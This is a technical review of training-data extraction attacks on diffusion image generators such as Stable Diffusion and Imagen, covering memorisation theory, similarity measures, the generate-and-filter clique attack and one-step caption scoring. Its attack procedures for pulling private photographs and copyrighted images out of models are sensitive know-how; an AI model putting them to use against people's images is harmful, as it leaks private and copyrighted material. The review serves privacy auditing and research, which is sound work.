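# Low-resource reconstruction of training images from image generators

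## How image generators come to reproduce training images

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen are diffusion models, neural networks that learn to remove noise from pictures. To produce a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images. Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion image-text pairs gathered automatically from the web.

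Most of an image generator's output matches no particular picture in its training set, but some does. A prompt can return a photograph of a real person, a company logo or a shop's product picture almost unchanged, and the user gets no warning. A reconstruction attack, also called an extraction attack, is a procedure that makes a trained model output training images or recognisable parts of them. Researchers build these attacks to find out how much private or copyrighted material they can extract from a model, and how easily.

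### Training and sampling

Training begins with a clean picture x₀, which the training program spoils on purpose. It picks a random step t between 0 and T (T is often 1,000), draws Gaussian noise ε, and mixes the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ ("alpha-bar") follows a fixed schedule that falls from 1 at the start to roughly 0 at step T. At ᾱₜ = 0.25, for instance, the picture keeps half its strength and the noise comes in at about 0.87. The network receives xₜ and t and has to predict the noise. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over pictures, steps and noise:

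L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's noise prediction and θ stands for its weights. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) introduced this simple form of the loss. The noise prediction also gives an estimate of the clean picture, which we get by solving the mixing formula: x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ) / √ᾱₜ.

Sampling runs in the other direction. The sampler, the part of the software that controls the steps, starts with pure noise and runs the network on it to get a first guess at a clean picture. *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) explains that each step takes a weighted mixture of the current noisy image and the guess, adds a little fresh noise, and passes the result to the next step. The last step produces the finished picture.

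Two inputs, the seed and the prompt, determine which picture the model generates. The seed is a number that fixes the random noise, and changing it while keeping the same prompt normally produces a different picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors for the denoising network. Stable Diffusion's first version uses the text encoder from CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP as a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The encoder produces 77 vectors, padding short prompts to that length, and the denoising network takes in all 77 at every step. Unconditional models take no prompt.

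A pixel-space model does all this on the pixel values themselves. A latent model, such as Stable Diffusion, first compresses each picture into a smaller array called the latent. It adds and removes noise there, and a decoder turns the final latent back into a picture. The loss has the same form, with the latent in place of the picture. Compression does not prevent copying. Sharma and Martiniani recovered memorised images from both Stable Diffusion v1.4 and a small pixel-space model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026). Much of the evidence in this field concerns v1.4, a fairly old model, because, according to *Finding DoRI* (2025), it is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts known to trigger copies.

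### What counts as a copy

A memorised image is a training image that the model can reproduce closely enough for someone to match it to the original. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) defines an image x as extractable if some efficient algorithm, which does not receive x as input, can obtain from the model an image x̂ with ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ, where ℓ is a distance and δ a threshold. The definition excludes x as an input because a model can recover a photograph from a slightly noisy copy even if it has not memorised it.

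The word "reconstruction" is used in several senses. Nasr and colleagues reserve it for completing a training image when the attacker already has part of it. *SoK*, a survey by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) of attacks on many kinds of model, uses it to mean recovering an entire training set. In work on image generators, it usually means, more loosely, getting training images out. Membership inference is a different task, in which the attacker already has an image and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Wen and colleagues call membership inference a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem.

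A verbatim copy matches one training image almost everywhere. A template copy, also called a template-memorised image, repeats a fixed layout or background while one region varies, such as the print on a T-shirt or the colour of a carpet. Webster (2023) first described template copies in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*. An image that shares only a style or subject with training images has a weaker resemblance to them than either kind of copy. For example, Stable Diffusion produces an entirely recognisable picture of Barack Obama on request, but Nasr and colleagues do not count it as memorised because it is far from every training photograph of him. They add that such a picture could still harm someone's privacy.

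In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) say that an output replicates training content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as a flip or a shift in colour. They exclude style because judgements of it are highly subjective and copyright law typically does not treat copying it as infringement. Their definition includes template copies, which a comparison of whole images can miss. *SolidMark* (2025) points out that neither the strict notion nor the object-level one has an exact mathematical definition. In practice, the choice of a similarity score and a cut-off determines what counts as replication.

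### Three measures of likeness

The ℓ2 distance compares two pictures pixel by pixel. Nasr and colleagues define it as the square root of the average squared difference, ℓ₂(a, b) = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d), where d is the number of values in the picture, and it runs from 0 to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by a distance of about 0.02. A small distance is good evidence of a copy only if the picture is detailed. With a strict threshold of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, nearly all the supposed copies were blue skies and green landscapes. A looser threshold would not have separated these from real copies, because one generated picture with a blue sky, which was not a copy, lay 0.06 from its nearest training image, while a real copy lay 0.07 from its own. The real copy differed in that almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away, so Nasr and colleagues switched to a relative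 distance, which divides the ℓ2 distance by the average distance to the 50 nearest training images. The pixel test can also miss copies, and Webster shows pictures that are plainly copies to the eye but fail the test because the crop is slightly different.

CLIP similarity measures how similar two images are in content. CLIP's image network turns each image into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Two different photographs of a beige rug in a living room can score high because they show the same sort of thing. The score is therefore useful for filtering millions of images, but a high score is weak evidence of copying.

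*A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD, which also compares vectors but is trained to recognise altered copies of the same picture. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large open image dataset, used SSCD to find duplicates that had been flipped, heavily cropped, shifted in colour or given a different background. Somepalli and colleagues tested SSCD against CLIP and eight other networks. When they had pasted an object from one photograph into another, SSCD scored 67 out of 100 in mean average precision, a measure of how high the true matches rank, and CLIP scored 20. CLIP did better at finding other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, scoring 40 to SSCD's 30.

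SSCD has become the standard score for memorisation, but studies use different cut-offs. Many count a copy from 0.5 upwards, while *Finding DoRI* requires more than 0.7. *MONET* also reports false matches among template-based pictures, which is a problem because product templates are among the things that models copy most.

### Why some images are memorised

For a finite training set the loss has a known best answer, and that answer is to copy. Write y₁, …, yₙ for the training images. The guess at the clean picture that minimises the loss is a weighted average of them:

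x̂₀ = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖xₜ − √ᾱₜ · yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ))

In a diffusion model, the denoiser with the lowest possible training error predicts a weighted average of the training images. Early in sampling, when noise dominates, many images share the weight. As the noise shrinks, the weight concentrates on the training image nearest the current sample, and sampling ends at that image. A network that reached this optimum could produce only its training images, which leaves open why actual models mostly do not copy them.

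Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that copying depends largely on how long a network trains relative to the size of its training set. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and checked at intervals how good the outputs were and how many were copies. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Good pictures appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copies appeared later, after a number of steps that grew in proportion to the number of images. With four million parameters, this was roughly 300 steps per image, so a network trained on a thousand images would start copying after about 300,000 steps. The network first learns a smooth approximation that hardly depends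 on the particular training pictures, and only much later the sharp solution that best fits the training objective and singles out each picture. Wider networks reached both stages sooner.

Larger training sets delay the point at which an image generator starts to reproduce its training images, even when each image is seen just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by training on all images at every step, which ruled out the explanation that the delay grows because each image in a larger set has been seen fewer times by any given step.

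The result explains why large training sets generally protect models against copying, but not why Stable Diffusion still copies certain pictures despite its vast training set. The experiments used no captions and networks of at most 16 million parameters, whereas Stable Diffusion has 890 million. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) noted in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* that copying disappears in models without prompts once the training set reaches about 30,000 images, yet appears in models trained on the far larger LAION data.

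In the formula for the best answer, a picture that occurs 500 times contributes 500 equal terms to the average, so it has 500 times the weight of a picture that occurs once. Captions can make the effect stronger, because the average then includes only images with the given caption. If only one picture has that caption, the average is that picture, at every noise level and for every seed. Real networks generalise between similar captions and never reach this extreme, but the evidence suggests that repeated images and unique captions affect them in a similar way.

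Duplication alone is a poor predictor of whether a model will copy a training image. Somepalli and colleagues searched eight million LAION entries for groups of at least 250 near-identical pictures and fed 40 captions from each group to Stable Diffusion v1.4. The model copied heavily only from groups whose captions were also similar. Webster found a similar pattern, in that pictures the model copied verbatim had duplicates with the same caption more often than heavily duplicated pictures in general did.

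Somepalli and colleagues then tested the link directly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small dataset. Copying increased when they repeated images with the same captions. It did not increase when they gave each repeated image up to 20 different captions, and more repetition of this kind even reduced it. When they varied only the captions, copying was lowest if every image had the caption "An image" and highest if each had its own description. Random strings of words fell in between. They compare specific captions to keys that retrieve particular images from the model's memory and work best when they are distinctive and fit the content. Longer training increased copying in all these settings.

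Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced part of this effect to how Stable Diffusion v1.4 pads short prompts. CLIP's training optimises only the vector at the end of the prompt, which summarises the whole text. Stable Diffusion v1.4 pads short prompts to 77 positions by repeating the end marker, so the denoising network receives dozens of near-copies of that summary. Kim and No took 458 prompts that reliably trigger copies and blanked out the vectors of the prompt's own words. The outputs stayed close to the originals, with a mean SSCD score of 0.42. When they instead kept the words and blanked out the end marker and padding, the score fell to 0.04. They also observed that exact copying largely vanished in version 2.1, which pads prompts differently, but this is weaker evidence than the experiment because the developers had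 also removed duplicates from that version's training data.

Even in a training set without duplicates, some pictures are more likely to be reproduced than others. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained models on unique artificial strings and on 10,000 CelebA faces. The models reproduced examples made up of common features before unusual ones. The models trained on strings repeated fragments of their training data too often even before they produced any complete copies. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues found that membership inference on CIFAR-10 worked best on the strangest-looking pictures. Both results can be true, since a rare picture may leave a clear trace in the loss without ever appearing in a sample. Common fragments matter particularly for template copies. Shop pictures that show the same room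 with different carpets are not duplicates as whole images, so Webster argues that ordinary de-duplication leaves them in the training set.

### What an attack needs

Attacks differ in how much they use of four resources, and using less of one often means using more of another. Computation is the easiest to count. The natural unit is one run of the network on one noisy image, and a finished picture takes from a handful to several dozen runs. Webster uses a cautious estimate of 16 runs per picture. At that rate, the 175 million images generated in Nasr and colleagues' caption-based attack would have taken 2.8 billion runs.

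The second resource is access to training data. An attacker may have the whole dataset and search it for duplicates, may know only what sort of website it came from, or may know nothing about it. Knowledge of prompts is related but separate. An attacker needs access to the training data to get its captions, but anyone can think of a phrase like "unisex T-shirt", and some attacks use no prompt at all.

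The fourth, access to the model, comes in degrees. With black-box access, the attacker sees only prompts and outputs. Sampler-level access adds control over the noising and denoising steps, so the attacker can, for example, add some noise to a chosen picture and have the model restore it. White-box access extends to the weights and gradients. Papers draw these lines differently. Nasr and colleagues class the denoising of arbitrary pictures as white-box, while *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a gray-box attacker who sees the intermediate image at each step. A black-box attacker may also know something about the training data. The one in Nasr and colleagues' paper knows captions from the training set.

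An attack may need far fewer resources to find a candidate, an output suspected of being memorised, than to verify it. Sharma and Martiniani repeatedly added noise to an image and had Stable Diffusion v1.4 remove it, with no prompt and no training data. The process settled on a room with a yellow chair and stayed there for more than 2,000 rounds, which made the room a candidate. A reverse image search then found almost the same room on shopping sites, with various artworks on its wall. This match shows that the picture exists on the web and makes its presence in the training data likely. Somepalli and colleagues, who had access to the LAION dataset, had earlier provided firmer proof by tracing the same scene to duplicated images in it. Verification by SSCD also requires a search through the training set, as *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) notes. Midjourney has not disclosed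 its training data, so an outsider can match one of its outputs to a picture on the web but can only infer that the model was trained on that picture.

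## Extraction with known captions and millions of generated images

The first systematic searches for copied images used captions from the training set as prompts. Somepalli and colleagues generated 9,000 images this way in December 2022. In January 2023, Nasr and colleagues (usually cited as Carlini et al.) generated 175 million. Their procedure became the baseline that later attacks try to match with fewer resources.

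### Nine thousand captions, one picture each

Somepalli and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion v1.4 copies when given captions from its own training data. Its developers had first trained it on more than two billion images, then fine-tuned it on 600 million that had passed an image-quality filter. The researchers could not store and search all of that data, so they used a subset of 12 million images from the final rounds of training. They drew 9,000 of these at random and generated one picture from each caption, using 50 denoising steps.

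Somepalli and colleagues then searched the 12 million images for the closest match to each generated picture. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, had a match with an SSCD score above 0.5. They report a significant amount of copying in this group, though later papers often describe all 170 as copies. Their tests on a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, give some reason not to treat every match above 0.5 as a copy. Scores there reached about 0.65, but even the best matches were very similar pictures rather than exact copies. The highest scores came from subjects that look much alike in every photograph, such as theatre curtains and bananas.

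They also tried a second detector, because comparing whole images can fail when a picture combines parts of several others. If a generated picture contains a car from one training image and a tree from another, it cannot be very close to both training images unless they are also close to each other, which they may not be. The second detector cuts each image's vector into chunks, compares the chunks one by one and keeps the highest score. It often flagged the same pictures as SSCD, but it also found more varied matches that were less alike pixel by pixel.

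None of the generated pictures matched the training image whose caption was used as the prompt, but some copied parts of images with other captions. For example, the caption "Hill Country Castle by R Del Angel" produced a picture whose object and background came from a listing for a portrait of the golfer Ben Hogan, with only the painting changed. In some cases a short phrase was responsible. When Somepalli and colleagues added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to various descriptions, including a painting of an avocado chair, about 20% of the outputs contained the same sofa from LAION.

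Duplication also played a part. The images that the model matched closely had an average of 34.1 duplicates in the subset, compared with 11.6 for a random image. The true rate of copying was probably higher than 1.88%, because the 12 million images made up less than 0.6% of the training data. For instance, Stable Diffusion reproduced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was among the 600 million fine-tuning images but not in the subset. But training captions may contain more of these key phrases than ordinary users' prompts, so the figure does not measure how often users receive copies.

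### The generate-and-filter attack

Nasr and colleagues set out to show that diffusion models memorise individual images, and they say they were not trying to design the most practical attack. Their attacker has black-box access and knows the captions of some training images, but cannot choose the seeds. They adapted generate-and-filter, a method from earlier work on language models that generates many outputs and then filters them for memorised ones.

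Nasr and colleagues first chose captions, starting from duplicated images because these are far more likely to be memorised. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) recount in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* that OpenAI had seen the same pattern in its own model. It collected prompts that often gave repeated outputs and found that the memorised images had many near-duplicates in the training set. Exact file comparison would miss most near-duplicates, but comparing pixels took too much computation. Nasr and colleagues put the training set at 160 million images, which makes about 13 quadrillion pairs, though Somepalli and colleagues give a far larger training set for the same model. Each image has 786,432 pixel values. Nasr and colleagues reduced each one to a CLIP vector of 512 numbers, which cut the computation per comparison by a factor of more than 1,500, and counted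 two images as near-duplicates if their vectors had a high cosine similarity. They kept the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.

Next, they generated 500 pictures from each caption, using a different seed for each picture. To save time, they used a sampler that takes fewer, larger denoising steps. It was about ten times as fast, but the pictures were of somewhat lower quality.

The filter relies on different seeds normally giving different pictures. If many seeds give nearly the same picture, the model has probably memorised it. For each caption, Nasr and colleagues compared all 124,750 pairs among the 500 pictures and linked any two that were nearly identical. They then found the largest clique, a set of pictures in which every pair is linked, and flagged it as a memorised image if it had at least 10 members. A single linked pair would already suggest memorisation, but requiring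 a clique gave fewer false alarms. They chose the threshold of 10 by hand to keep false alarms acceptably low.

The ordinary ℓ2 distance linked too many unrelated pictures, for example those with the same grey background. Nasr and colleagues replaced it with a tiled distance. They cut each 512 × 512 picture into 16 square tiles, measured the ℓ2 distance between corresponding tiles and kept the largest value:

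d(a, b) = max ℓ₂(aₖ, bₖ), for tiles k = 1, …, 16

If two pictures are identical in 15 of 16 tiles and differ by 0.4 in the last one, the ordinary distance between them is √(0.4² / 16) = 0.1, which looks like a close match. The tiled distance is 0.4. Under the tiled distance, two pictures therefore count as nearly identical only if they are close in every tile.

Finally, Nasr and colleagues ranked the flagged cliques by how close their members were to each other and compared the results with the training images. For this comparison, they returned to the ordinary ℓ2 distance and required it to be at most 0.15.

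### One caption from start to finish

The attack's best-known example is a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist. The training set contains her Wikipedia profile photograph with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". In the first step, the attacker finds that the photograph has many near-duplicates and adds its caption to the list of prompts. The model then generates 500 pictures from that caption. If it had not memorised the photograph, we would expect 500 different pictures, perhaps of a similar woman with different poses, clothes or backgrounds. The attacker flags the caption only if at least 10 of the pictures agree with each other in all 16 tiles.

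In the last step, the attacker compares the candidate with the original for the first time. The generated portrait that Nasr and colleagues print lies at a distance of 0.031 from the training photograph, well below the limit of 0.15 and not much more than the 0.02 that JPEG compression causes. They produced it with only the name "Ann Graham Lotz" as the prompt, so in this case an attacker would have had to think of her name but would not have needed the full caption.

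### 94, 107 and 109 images

Ninety-four extracted images met the strict distance rule. Nasr and colleagues also checked the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures by eye and found 13 more near-copies whose distances were above the 0.15 limit. A shifted crop can push a near-copy over the limit, because Stable Diffusion was trained on random square crops of non-square pictures.

Together these make 107 images. The January 2023 preprint gives the total as 109, which does not match its own figures of 94 and 13. Nasr and colleagues give 107 in the version published in August 2023, but later papers, including those by Yarkoni and colleagues and Sharma and Martiniani, repeat 109. The correct total is 107, though the difference is too small to affect any conclusion about the model.

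The filter's 50 highest-ranked images included no false alarms, and the attack could recover all the memorised images with more than half of its guesses correct. Most false alarms were groups of pictures that were close in tiled distance but were not near-perfect copies of a training image.

Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Products for sale made up 17%, logos and posters 14%, and the rest was mostly other art and graphics. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use, and another 61% had no notice but may be covered by the website's general copyright. Most had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, but Nasr and colleagues had searched only among heavily duplicated images, so this does not show that extraction requires 100 copies.

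Only about one caption in 3,300 gave a confirmed image, and the attack generated 1.6 million pictures for each image it recovered. Somepalli and colleagues found a close match for one generated picture in 53, but they counted every output above a similarity score, and a shared sofa could be enough to reach that score. Nasr and colleagues counted distinct training images and required a near-copy of the whole picture. Each image they counted also had at least 10 generated copies. Neither study's figure measures how likely an ordinary prompt is to return a copy.

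### Imagen and images without duplicates

Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on Imagen, Google's two-billion-parameter model. They tested only the 1,000 most duplicated images, generated 500 pictures for each, and identified 23 of the 1,000 as memorised. They did not publish the images because part of Imagen's training data was private.

They regard this rate of 2.3% as significantly higher than Stable Diffusion's rate of about 0.03%. However, this direct comparison is unfair because the Stable Diffusion figure covers the 350,000 most duplicated images. Most of these must be less duplicated than the top 1,000, so we would expect a lower rate even from an equally leaky model.

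A second experiment compares the two models more directly. Nasr and colleagues measured how far each image's CLIP vector was, on average, from those of its 1,000 nearest neighbours, then attacked the most isolated images. Imagen reproduced 3 of the top 500, none of which had a duplicate in the training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the top 10,000. Nasr and colleagues suggest that Imagen memorises more because its network is larger and was trained for longer on a smaller dataset, but they did not test these explanations separately on the large models. The three images are important for privacy because they show that a model can reproduce a picture that appears only once in its training data.

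### CIFAR-10 and the effect of removing duplicates

Large models are too expensive to retrain for an experiment, so Nasr and colleagues trained 16 diffusion models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of its 50,000 pictures. They generated 2¹⁶ pictures from each model, or 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) in total. Because these models took no prompts, they compared the generated pictures directly with the training set, using the relative ℓ2 distance, rather than searching groups of 500 pictures for cliques. They extracted 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

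They used this comparison to measure how much the models had memorised, and say it was not a realistic attack because anyone who can run it already has the images. The figure of 1,280 is also a total across 16 models trained on half-sized sets. Nasr and colleagues generated a million images from each of two diffusion models that other researchers had trained on all of CIFAR-10, and extracted 232 training images from one and 301 from the other. These lower figures better indicate how many images can be extracted from a single model.

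The same test on five generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator, gave between 49 and 150 images each. A GAN's generator never receives the training images directly. It learns from the output of a second network trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. Even so, both types of model tended to memorise the same images. One GAN that Nasr and colleagues trained themselves had memorised 361 images, of which 244 were also among the 1,280 from the diffusion models. Chance would have produced an overlap of about 10, so some images are evidently easier to memorise than others, whatever the type of model.

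An attacker who already has part of an image can do better. Nasr and colleagues covered the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and had a model fill in each one 5,000 times. To rank the results, they divided the model's loss on each completed picture by the loss of a second model that had not seen the original. The best completions were clearly closer to the original when the first model had trained on it. This attack requires white-box access and a second model, so it is much more demanding than sending prompts.

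Nasr and colleagues also tested deduplication on CIFAR-10. They used a program that compares images to remove those with a similarity above 0.85, which were 5,275 of the 50,000 pictures. After retraining, they again generated 2²⁰ pictures and recovered 986 training images, 23% fewer than the 1,280 recovered before. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, because the 1,280 came from 16 models, while the researchers describe retraining "a diffusion model".

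Nasr and colleagues expected deduplication to help far more in large models such as Stable Diffusion, where they had seen a much stronger link between duplication and extraction. Webster's later comparison partly supports this. It found 71 exact copies in Stable Diffusion's first version and 4 in the second, whose developers had removed duplicates, but the second version still had 21 template copies. Nasr and colleagues also tried training on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy, which limits and blurs each picture's influence on the model, but the training failed every time.

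### What the attacker must have

The attack needs only black-box access to the model, but it requires a lot of data, some of it before the model generates any images.

To choose the captions, the attacker has to rank the training images by how often they occur, which requires the captions and either the images or their CLIP vectors. Nasr and colleagues point out that their extraction procedure uses only the captions, not the real images. That is true of the generating and filtering steps, but they chose the captions by searching the whole training set. An outsider could run this search for Stable Diffusion, whose training data are public, but not for Imagen. Nasr and colleagues suggest that attackers might be able to guess captions in some sensitive settings, such as medical images with labels in a standard format, but they did not test this.

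Generating the images takes a lot of computation but no data, and most of that computation goes to captions that yield no training images. Webster discarded unpromising captions early by scoring them after a single denoising step, which cut the number of network runs by a factor of about 2,000.

The clique search needs no training data either, but running it over all the captions takes about 44 billion comparisons between pairs of images. Verification again requires the original images. An attacker could skip verification for the strongest candidates, since the first 50 were all genuine, but could not tell where the reliable part of the list ended. For the weaker candidates, the attacker could use a reverse image search instead of the training set, with less certainty.

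The attack therefore suits a developer or auditor who has the training data and wants to measure what can be extracted from a model. Nasr and colleagues mainly present it this way. It is less useful for estimating what an outsider could extract from a model whose training data are secret.

### Copies that the clique rule overlooks

The rule of 10 in 500 means that a caption has to produce the same picture about 2% of the time. If each seed independently has a 4% chance of giving the copy, the attack will almost certainly collect 10 copies. At 2% it succeeds a little more than half the time, and at 1% only about 3% of the time, even though it generates five copies on average. Yarkoni and colleagues matched some generated pictures to a particular source although the model had produced them fewer than 10 times, and in some cases only once. A filter that looks for repetition will miss a private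 photograph that appears once in 500 attempts, even though that is still a leak.

The rule also works poorly when one prompt produces several memorised images. Nasr and colleagues' test uses only the largest clique for each caption. If the copies are divided among several pictures, each group may be too small to count, and if two groups are large enough, the test flags only one. Yarkoni and colleagues criticise the underlying assumption that one text belongs to one image. They found product phrases that produced a mixture of different templates and new pictures.

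Partial copies are also a problem because the tiled distance was designed to reject them. For example, a prompt might always return the same sofa and wall, with a different painting above the sofa each time. Most of the picture is a copy, but the tiles with the painting differ, so no two outputs count as nearly identical and no clique forms. The second detector of Somepalli and colleagues instead keeps the score of the best-matching part, so the sofa alone can be enough for a match. However, it also finds matches that are merely similar in content, while the tiled distance rarely matches images just because they share a subject.

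An attacker can miss a copy that the filter flags by comparing it with the wrong original. On Imagen, Nasr and colleagues compared each generated picture only with the training image whose caption they had used as the prompt. This finds copies like the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, but it would have missed all the copies that Somepalli and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion, because each one matched a training image whose caption differed from the prompt.

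## Scoring captions after one denoising step

Webster found a quick way to discard the many captions that yield no training images. When Stable Diffusion has memorised a caption's image, it often produces a recognisable version after a single denoising step, while other captions give only a blur. An attacker can therefore score a caption with one run of the network instead of generating 500 finished pictures. But Webster still took the captions from the training set, starting with those of heavily duplicated images.

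### Searching two billion images for duplicates

In *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, Webster et al. (2023) had already searched LAION-2B, the English-language part of LAION-5B, for duplicates. They compressed the CLIP vectors of its two billion images into an index that fits in 25 gigabytes, according to the project page of their software, *SNIP*.

Compression distorts distances, so even an image's own index entry lies some way from its vector. The entry of an identical image lies equally far away. Webster and colleagues therefore counted image y as a duplicate of x if

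|d(x, x) − d(x, y)| / d(x, x) < 0.01

where d(x, y) is the distance from the vector of x to the index entry of y. On a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, the search took several days and found up to 682 million duplicates, about a third of the dataset. Of a random sample of flagged images, 91% were also duplicates according to the uncompressed CLIP vectors. This shows that the index agrees with CLIP, which is not quite the same as showing that the images are duplicates.

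Webster and colleagues wanted to find many duplicates quickly rather than all of them, and they say their method misses some. It also compares only whole images, so it can miss the groups of shop photographs that template copies come from.

They then generated nine pictures from the caption of each of 100 heavily duplicated images, looked through the 900 results by hand, and found several new copies. One caption, "Rambo 5 und Rocky Spin-Off - Sylvester Stallone gibt Updates", produced the same photograph for every seed. Other images had just as many duplicates, but the model did not copy them. While repeating this kind of small experiment, Webster noticed that the copies appeared after one denoising step.

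### Why a memorised caption gives a picture at once

At the first step the input is almost pure noise, so under the formula for the best possible denoiser, the best guess is the plain average of all the training images that fit the caption. This average is a blur for an ordinary caption, which fits many different pictures, and is the training image itself when the caption belongs to only one.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked this out for a network that has learned a caption and its image x* almost perfectly. Let ε_T be the network's expected loss on that pair at the noisiest step T. The probability that its first guess lies within a distance r of x* is then at least

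1 − ((1 − ᾱ_T) / ᾱ_T) · (ε_T / r²)

up to an error that vanishes as ᾱ_T approaches zero. The condition is demanding. At ᾱ_T = 0.005, for example, the first factor is 199, so the loss has to be far smaller than r² for the bound to guarantee anything.

At each step, Stable Diffusion makes a second prediction without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two. This technique, classifier-free guidance, makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At the first step, the prediction without a prompt is close to μ, the average of all the training images. The combined guess is therefore close to μ + g(x* − μ), where x* is the memorised image and g is the strength of the guidance, often 7.5, so guidance amplifies whatever distinguishes the memorised image from the average. Kim and colleagues assume an ideal denoiser, so their result explains how one-step copies can arise but does not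 predict which captions will produce them.

### Two scores

The denoising confidence score measures how much the network changes the noise in one step:

DCS(c) = ‖σ₁ε − D(σ₁ε, c)‖²

Here c is the caption, ε is random noise, σ₁ is the noise level at the start of sampling, and D is the network's estimate of the clean picture. The attacker flags captions that score above a chosen threshold. A sharp picture ends up further from the noise than a blurry one, probably because it has more contrast. Webster calls this attack white-box but notes that it does not use the model's weights. In practice, the attacker needs only enough access to the sampler to control the noise and see the result.

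The edge consistency score needs less access. The attacker generates one-step pictures from J different seeds and runs an edge detector on each, which marks every pixel as edge or not. The score is the number of pixels that are edges in a large enough share of the pictures:

ECS(c) = ‖ [ (1/J) Σⱼ Edge(Gen(c, rⱼ, T = 1)) ≥ γ ] ‖²

Gen(c, rⱼ, T = 1) is the picture generated from caption c and seed rⱼ in one step, and γ is the share of pictures that must have an edge at a pixel for it to count. The bracket is 1 where this condition holds and 0 elsewhere, so its squared norm is the number of pixels that count. For example, with four seeds and γ = 0.75, a pixel counts if at least three of the four pictures have an edge there. The number is low for blurry pictures, which have few edges, and for pictures that differ from each other, because their edges are in different places.

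Webster calls this score black-box, although the attacker must be able to set the number of denoising steps, as Midjourney's users could. The black-box score was much less precise than the denoising score, and some of the highest-scoring captions produced textures or mostly plain backgrounds rather than copies.

Later detectors also rely on the first step. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. With only the first step of one picture per prompt, this method detected 76% of memorised prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate, in 0.2 seconds. Comparing 16 finished pictures with each other by SSCD detected 52% and took 40 seconds. *Finding NeMo* (2024) compares the first noise prediction across seeds and finds it more consistent for memorised prompts.

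Wen and colleagues' result probably overstates how well their method works, because the 500 memorised prompts they used came from Webster. Webster had found these prompts with first-step scores, so they were less likely to include copies that take shape later. The signal may also depend on having a prompt. According to *JaRS* (2026), the earliest steps best separated memorised pictures from others in three text-to-image models, but steps in the middle of sampling did so in a model without prompts that had memorised a small watermark.

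### From two million captions to labelled copies

Webster took the two million most duplicated images in LAION-2B and computed each caption's denoising score on Stable Diffusion v1, using one network run per caption. The 30,000 highest-scoring captions then went through the edge test, which took four network runs each, one per seed. For the most promising captions, Webster also generated 500 full pictures and applied the clique rule from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which removed many false alarms.

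To decide which outputs were copies, Webster first compared each generated picture with the training image that had the same caption, using a slightly looser limit than that paper had set, and removed false matches by hand. Some captions failed this test even though they gave a sharp picture after one step, so Webster searched LAION-2B for the nearest neighbours of those pictures. A few were exact copies of an image with a different caption. Many others matched families of shop photographs that were identical except in one region, such as a flooring company's pictures of the same room with dozens of different carpets.

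This is how Webster discovered template copies, and why labelling them takes two extra steps. Retrieval is necessary because the caption's own image may show a different member of the family, or a different template altogether. Masking is necessary because a new carpet can make the distance large even when everything else in the room matches. The masked distance is

min over j, k of ‖m ⊙ (nₖ − gⱼ)‖²

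where gⱼ is the picture from seed j and nₖ is its k-th nearest neighbour in LAION-2B. The mask m is 0 in the region that varies and 1 elsewhere, so multiplying by it (⊙) removes the carpet from the comparison.

The procedure undercounts template copies. Webster left out pictures with plain white backgrounds, where a small distance means little, and these are common in online shops. A slightly different crop or a small distortion was also enough for an obvious copy to fail. The resulting counts are as follows:

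| Model | Duplicates removed before training | Exact copy of the caption's image | Exact copy of another image | Template copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 14 | 29 |
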